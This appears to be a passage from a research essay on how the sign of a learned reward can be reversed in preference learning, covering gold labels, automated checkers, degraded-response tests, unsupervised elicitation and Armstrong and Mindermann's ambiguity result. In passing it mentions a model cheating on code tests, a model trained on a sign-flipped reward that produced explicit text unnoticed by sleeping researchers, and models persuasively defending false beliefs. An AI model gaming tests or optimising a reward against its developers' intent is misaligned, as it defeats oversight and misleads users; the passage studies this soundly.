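For the weakest judges, labelling 5% of the items reduced the AUC from 0.650 to 0.517, and the researchers had to label half of the items to restore it. This happened because the fit without gold labels assumed a positive J, while the fits with gold labels dropped this assumption and had to learn the direction from the labels. At 5%, there were only five to seven labelled items, and six of the 15 fits were reversed. If nine fits have an AUC of 0.65 and six have 0.35, the average is 0.53, so the reversals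 explain nearly all of the fall.

The calculation for gold comparisons supports the same conclusion. An AUC of 0.65 corresponds to q = 0.65, for which the bound requires 103 comparisons. Seven labelled items make only about three separate pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, and three such comparisons would give the wrong direction 28% of the time.

J was positive in these settings, so the researchers gave up a true assumption and then needed labels for half the data to make up for it. A developer with seven gold labels and a weak judge would do better to keep the assumption until there are enough labels to test it.

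The same few labels greatly improved the estimated share of correct responses, because the labelled items give a direct estimate of that share. The improvement is partly artificial, since the researchers chose the labelled items to match the true class proportions, which nobody could do without already knowing those proportions.

Where J was negative, the results depended on the number of labels. In a simulation with 500 items and J = −0.30, 50 randomly chosen labels raised the AUC from 0.27 to 0.72. In the seven real settings where J was zero or negative, labelling a tenth of the items raised the AUC only from 0.368 to 0.406, so the rankings were still mostly reversed. Each of these settings had about 100 items, so a tenth was only about ten labels, two or three of them for correct responses.

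### Checkable answers and expert labels

For mathematics and code, a program can sometimes supply the gold label by comparing a response with a known answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes such answers and programs as often costly or impractical to obtain. Some researchers instead treat the most common answer among a model's attempts as correct, which again assumes the model is usually right.

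Checkers also make mistakes. A standard rule-based checker was right on only 66.95% of the easier items in the reasoning benchmark used for the latent-class study, mainly because it failed on answers equivalent to the reference but written differently. A checker that picked the better response in 67% of pairs could still determine the sign of a reward with q = 0.7, but would need about 500 comparisons. More seriously, the reward may have the correct sign for arithmetic but the wrong one for poems, where no program can check it.

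Expert labels cover more kinds of response. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used them when they trained language models to continue stories and summarise texts. The company that supplied their annotators had trusted workers label a set of items and kept the items on which several of these workers agreed. It then mixed these items, unmarked, into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

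Afterwards, two of the researchers labelled a sample of the same items. Each item had four options, so people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, two annotators agreed 46% of the time, compared with 38% for an annotator and a researcher. The difference is within the margin of error, but annotators who shared a standard different from the researchers' would produce a difference in this direction.

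Another result suggested such a standard. Annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that annotators were looking mainly for copied text because copying is quick to check. Expert labels can reveal a shared habit like this, which would be mistaken for accuracy if annotators were judged by how often they agreed with each other. But anyone using expert labels this way has to assume that the experts' standard is the right one, and here the researchers agreed with each other only 61% of the time.

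Labels that a developer derives from the noisy data cannot fix the direction of the reward. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels in two datasets, reversed the 20–25% of labels that conflicted with the model's predictions, and used the result as ground truth. Training a language model on the altered labels raised its win rate over the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on one dataset and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the other. The reversals probably corrected some careless errors. But the procedure fails when most of the original labels are the opposite of the true preferences, and so do the substitute gold pairs that Chen and colleagues build from agreement.

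### Deliberately degraded responses

A developer can also create gold comparisons by making a response worse on purpose, for example by inserting a false statement or deleting a step from a proof. The original is then known to be better. If the damage is severe, the developer can use the pairs to test annotators as well as the reward. By the same bound, 15 pairs are enough to tell whether an annotator is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time.

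The method assumes that if the reward and the annotators tend to prefer the better response in degraded pairs, they also do so in ordinary pairs. But an annotator who notices an absurd claim may still believe a well-argued false one. Cutting off the end of a response also makes it shorter, so a reward that only favours length would pass the test. The developer should therefore include some edits that make the response longer and worse, such as padding or an irrelevant paragraph.

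### A pretrained model's own judgment

Before anyone trains it on preferences, a language model has already learned a great deal from text about what people consider helpful or harmful. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses this knowledge to label comparisons without human help. Each comparison is written as a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The paper's algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, usually starts by randomly labeling eight claims true or false. It then adds and revises labels to raise a score, which is higher when the model can predict each label from all the others and lower when labels contradict each other.

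Consistency alone would not fix the direction of the reward. Suppose the claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Labelling both claims true and their opposites false is consistent, but so is labelling both claims false and their opposites true. The model assigns a higher probability to the first labelling because it has learned what "harmless" means.

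*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced an earlier method that lacks this advantage. It searches inside a model for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, and requires the probabilities for "Yes" and "No" to be consistent and confident. But 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" meet that requirement as well as the reverse, so label switching can still occur. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested the method, they followed its inventors and reported the better of the two directions, which can only be identified with gold labels. On preference data it was still only 53.0% accurate, compared with 68.0% for their own method.

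Training on people's labels gave 65.5% on the same data. The reference answers were majority votes of four people, so the test assumes that most people are right. A more practical test compared two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. One was trained with a reward model that had learned from the algorithm's labels, and the other with human labels. The first scored as well as the second on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so this test also measured agreement with an existing standard.

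The starting labels matter less here than in Crowd-BT, where starting on the wrong side reverses the ranking. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong on a test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately. The model's prior knowledge was apparently strong enough to correct the labels.

That knowledge has to include the preference itself. The researchers built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The algorithm did no better than chance. They recommend checking whether the model interprets the preference as intended, even for a familiar idea such as helpfulness.

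### A reversed reward that people noticed

Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained a language model on a reversed reward. The task was to continue stories in a positive and happy way. While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that changed the sign of the reward. The annotators' labels did not cause the reversal.

The bug reversed the sign of the whole training objective and, separately, the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The two changes cancelled out for the penalty, so it still kept the text natural. Without the second change, the penalty would have become a bonus, which would normally produce gibberish. The model instead wrote fluent text with the lowest reward it could find. The instructions had told annotators to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote only those, even when the story began innocently.

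The researchers were asleep when this happened and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving every annotator a way to stop the process, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota production line.

A reward model that had learned −r through label switching would lead to the same objective. The measured reward would rise during training as usual, so a developer would have to read the text to find the problem. In this case reading it was enough, because the output was so bad that a single comparison with the original model's text would have shown which direction of the reward was correct. A language model that has learned to defend false beliefs persuasively also writes fluent text, but a reader who doesn't know the facts may prefer it.

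### Why behaviour and simplicity leave the sign open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of the ambiguity. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, and the behaviour is p(R). For any planner p there is an opposite planner −p, defined by

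(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Applying the opposite planner to the opposite reward gives

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Someone with a perfectly rational planner p and reward R behaves exactly like someone with planner −p and reward −R, who always does the worst thing for −R. In Crowd-BT, η plays the role of the planner, and replacing η with 1 − η is the change from p to −p. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour can't help.

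When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner p and the reward R. A program for (p, R) needs only two extra minus signs to describe (−p, −R), so the lengths are nearly the same. Some useless explanations are also short, such as one in which the person wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify every human bias.

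Simplicity does not reliably favour (p, R) over the pair with both signs reversed. Two extra minus signs make a program longer, but which planner needs the minus sign depends on the programming language and on which planner the programmer writes first. In a reward model, reversing the signs in the last layer changes neither the number of weights nor their sizes, so a penalty on large weights is the same for r and −r.

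Another objection is that the argument would also count against using simplicity in physics, where it works well even though a physicist could explain every event by a law that just lists them all. This counts somewhat against the conjecture about useless explanations, which Armstrong and Mindermann support only with informal arguments. But it doesn't help to choose between (p, R) and (−p, −R), which are about equally simple even if the conjecture is false. Physicists can often leave such a choice open because both explanations make the same predictions, but a developer has to choose because the next step is to train a language model to maximise R.

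People also say what they want. For example, someone who watches television all evening may say that they had meant to exercise. This is useful evidence only if we assume that they are sincere and know what they want, because an anti-rational person who wanted the opposite could say the same thing.

Armstrong and Mindermann remain hopeful despite their result. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and propose looking for the smallest set that would let data settle the rest. They mention a promising first attempt, which starts with a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors, much as Crowd-BT starts by treating annotators as perfect.

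The better-than-chance assumption and trust in a gold label are both normative in this sense, but trust in a gold label can be easier to defend. Anyone can check whether a summary contradicts the post it summarises, while on many topics it is an open question whether thousands of annotators usually recognise the better response.
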